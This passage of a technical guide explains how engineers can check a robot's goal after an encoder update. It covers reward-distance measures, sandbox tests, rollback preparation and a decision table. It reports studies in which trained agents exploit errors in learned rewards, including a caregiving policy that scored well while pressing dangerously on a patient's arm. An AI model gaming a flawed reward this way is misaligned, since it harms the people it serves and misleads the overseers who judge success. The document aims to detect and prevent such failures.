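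E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

The average is over the states S′ to which action a actually leads, and V(s) is the total discounted reward that a fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, collects from state s. The method then divides each adjusted reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. Like EPIC, STARC is unaffected by scaling and shaping. It is also unaffected by rewards for impossible transitions and by changes that keep the expected reward of every action the same.

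The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Write J for a policy's total old reward. If the new reward ranks policy 2 at least as high as policy 1, then

J(policy 1) − J(policy 2) ≤ U × (highest J − lowest J) × distance

where U is a constant. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower bound: if the distance is large, there is a pair of policies for which the loss is large. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss. The proofs assume finite numbers of states and actions. They also apply to one environment, so a robot that moves to another kitchen needs a new measurement. EPIC's bound doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions, provided the sample still covers what the agent does.

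On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC distances had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The estimates were less reliable in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states. The distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it is 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward, so the order was right but the values were too high. Engineers can measure this noise by first comparing the old reward with a shaped copy of itself. Nyanhongo and colleagues point out that estimating V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which removes much of the reason for using a distance.

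### Letting an agent look for errors

In the fourth step, the engineers let an agent pursue the moved objective in a simulator or a fenced-off kitchen with cheap cups, where it can do no harm. An existing policy mostly revisits familiar states, so they should also train a new policy from scratch or start the planner from many different positions.

In the maze experiment, the policies trained alongside the two rewards learned from demonstrations got returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best possible. New agents trained on the same finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7.

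McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of failure in a simulated running task in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They learned a reward from comparisons of an agent's attempts, froze it and trained new agents on it. When they trained the original agent for longer, its return rose but the new agents' returns fell. They suggest that the better-trained agent produced too few poor attempts to learn the reward from. For a moved goal, this is a reason to include a robot's clumsy attempts among the paired samples.

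They also found that averaging five reward networks was a partial remedy in a small two-room world. Every new agent then did at least as well as the original, whereas some had received almost no reward with a single network. Engineers could likewise fit several maps to different samples and average the scores, although the experiment did not test maps.

The engineers should run the planner at its normal search effort and then at a much higher one, because over-optimisation may appear only in longer searches. If the moved score keeps rising while the judged success rate falls, the planner is exploiting an error. They should also run the old objective in the same sandbox for comparison, since a poor result may come from the training method.

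The test should use human judgement or the simulator's records to decide what counts as success, because a judgement based on the new embeddings would share their errors. In *Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025), agents earn a reward when the current embedding is close enough to the goal embedding, but the evaluation uses their true position, which they never see.

Video may not be enough to judge success either. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two people watched recordings of trained robots and rated whether each robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients. One policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. For the cup, the judges need several camera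 angles, since a broken side can face away from the camera, and perhaps a force sensor.

A sandbox test covers only the choices that come up in it. Suppose the designers want the cup on the shelf, with the counter as second choice and the floor as last, but the moved reward ranks the shelf first and the floor second. The robot behaves correctly while the shelf has space, but puts the cup on the floor when the shelf is full. The tests should therefore include situations where the best outcome is impossible.

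### Keeping the old encoder

After release, engineers can still use the old encoder to score the same camera images, without letting it control the robot. They review the cases that meet the old objective or the new one, but not both. They should also check a random sample of the cases that meet both, which is weak evidence of success because an attempt that breaks the cup may still meet both objectives.

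To roll back an update, the developers need the old encoder, preprocessing settings, goal embeddings and thresholds, along with any predictor, policy or reward head trained on the old embeddings. Restoring only the encoder would create a mismatch between it and the updated components. Goals that users add after the update have no embeddings in the old space, so the robot should save their source images and encode them with both the old and new encoders.

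Before release, the developers should write down the conditions for a rollback and rehearse the rollback once. The conditions could include any confirmed false success that involves damage or injury, or a rate of missed successes higher than the old system's. A rollback restores the old objective but can't undo physical damage, such as a broken cup, so the robot should start with tasks where mistakes do little harm.

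### Accept, re-encode or ask again

If the goal's source record exists, the developers should put the re-encoded goal through the same tests as the moved one from the start, because it takes only one extra run of the encoder. They can then decide as follows:

| Test result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The moved goal makes no new serious error on labelled states, matches the old system's judged success in the sandbox and holds up under longer searches | Accept the update, with rollback ready |
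| The moved goal fails, but the re-encoded goal passes | Use the re-encoded goal and reset its threshold |
| The new encoder separates cases that the old one merged, and the labels don't say which count as success | Ask the designers to specify the goal again |
| The labellers disagree, or the old goal also fails on their labels | Ask the designers to specify the goal again |
| The new encoder gives the same embedding to states that the labels separate | Keep the old encoder for the reward, or train the new one further |

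The conditions for acceptance don't include a low EPIC or STARC distance from the labels, because the Mirage reward also had a low distance. A high distance is still a good reason to stop before the sandbox test.

When the developers go back to the designers, they should bring concrete cases, such as the pairs whose similarity changed most, the states near the threshold and the highest-scoring states from the sandbox. A designer who sees a broken cup on the shelf, for example, can say at once whether that state meets the goal, and the answer becomes a label for the next update.
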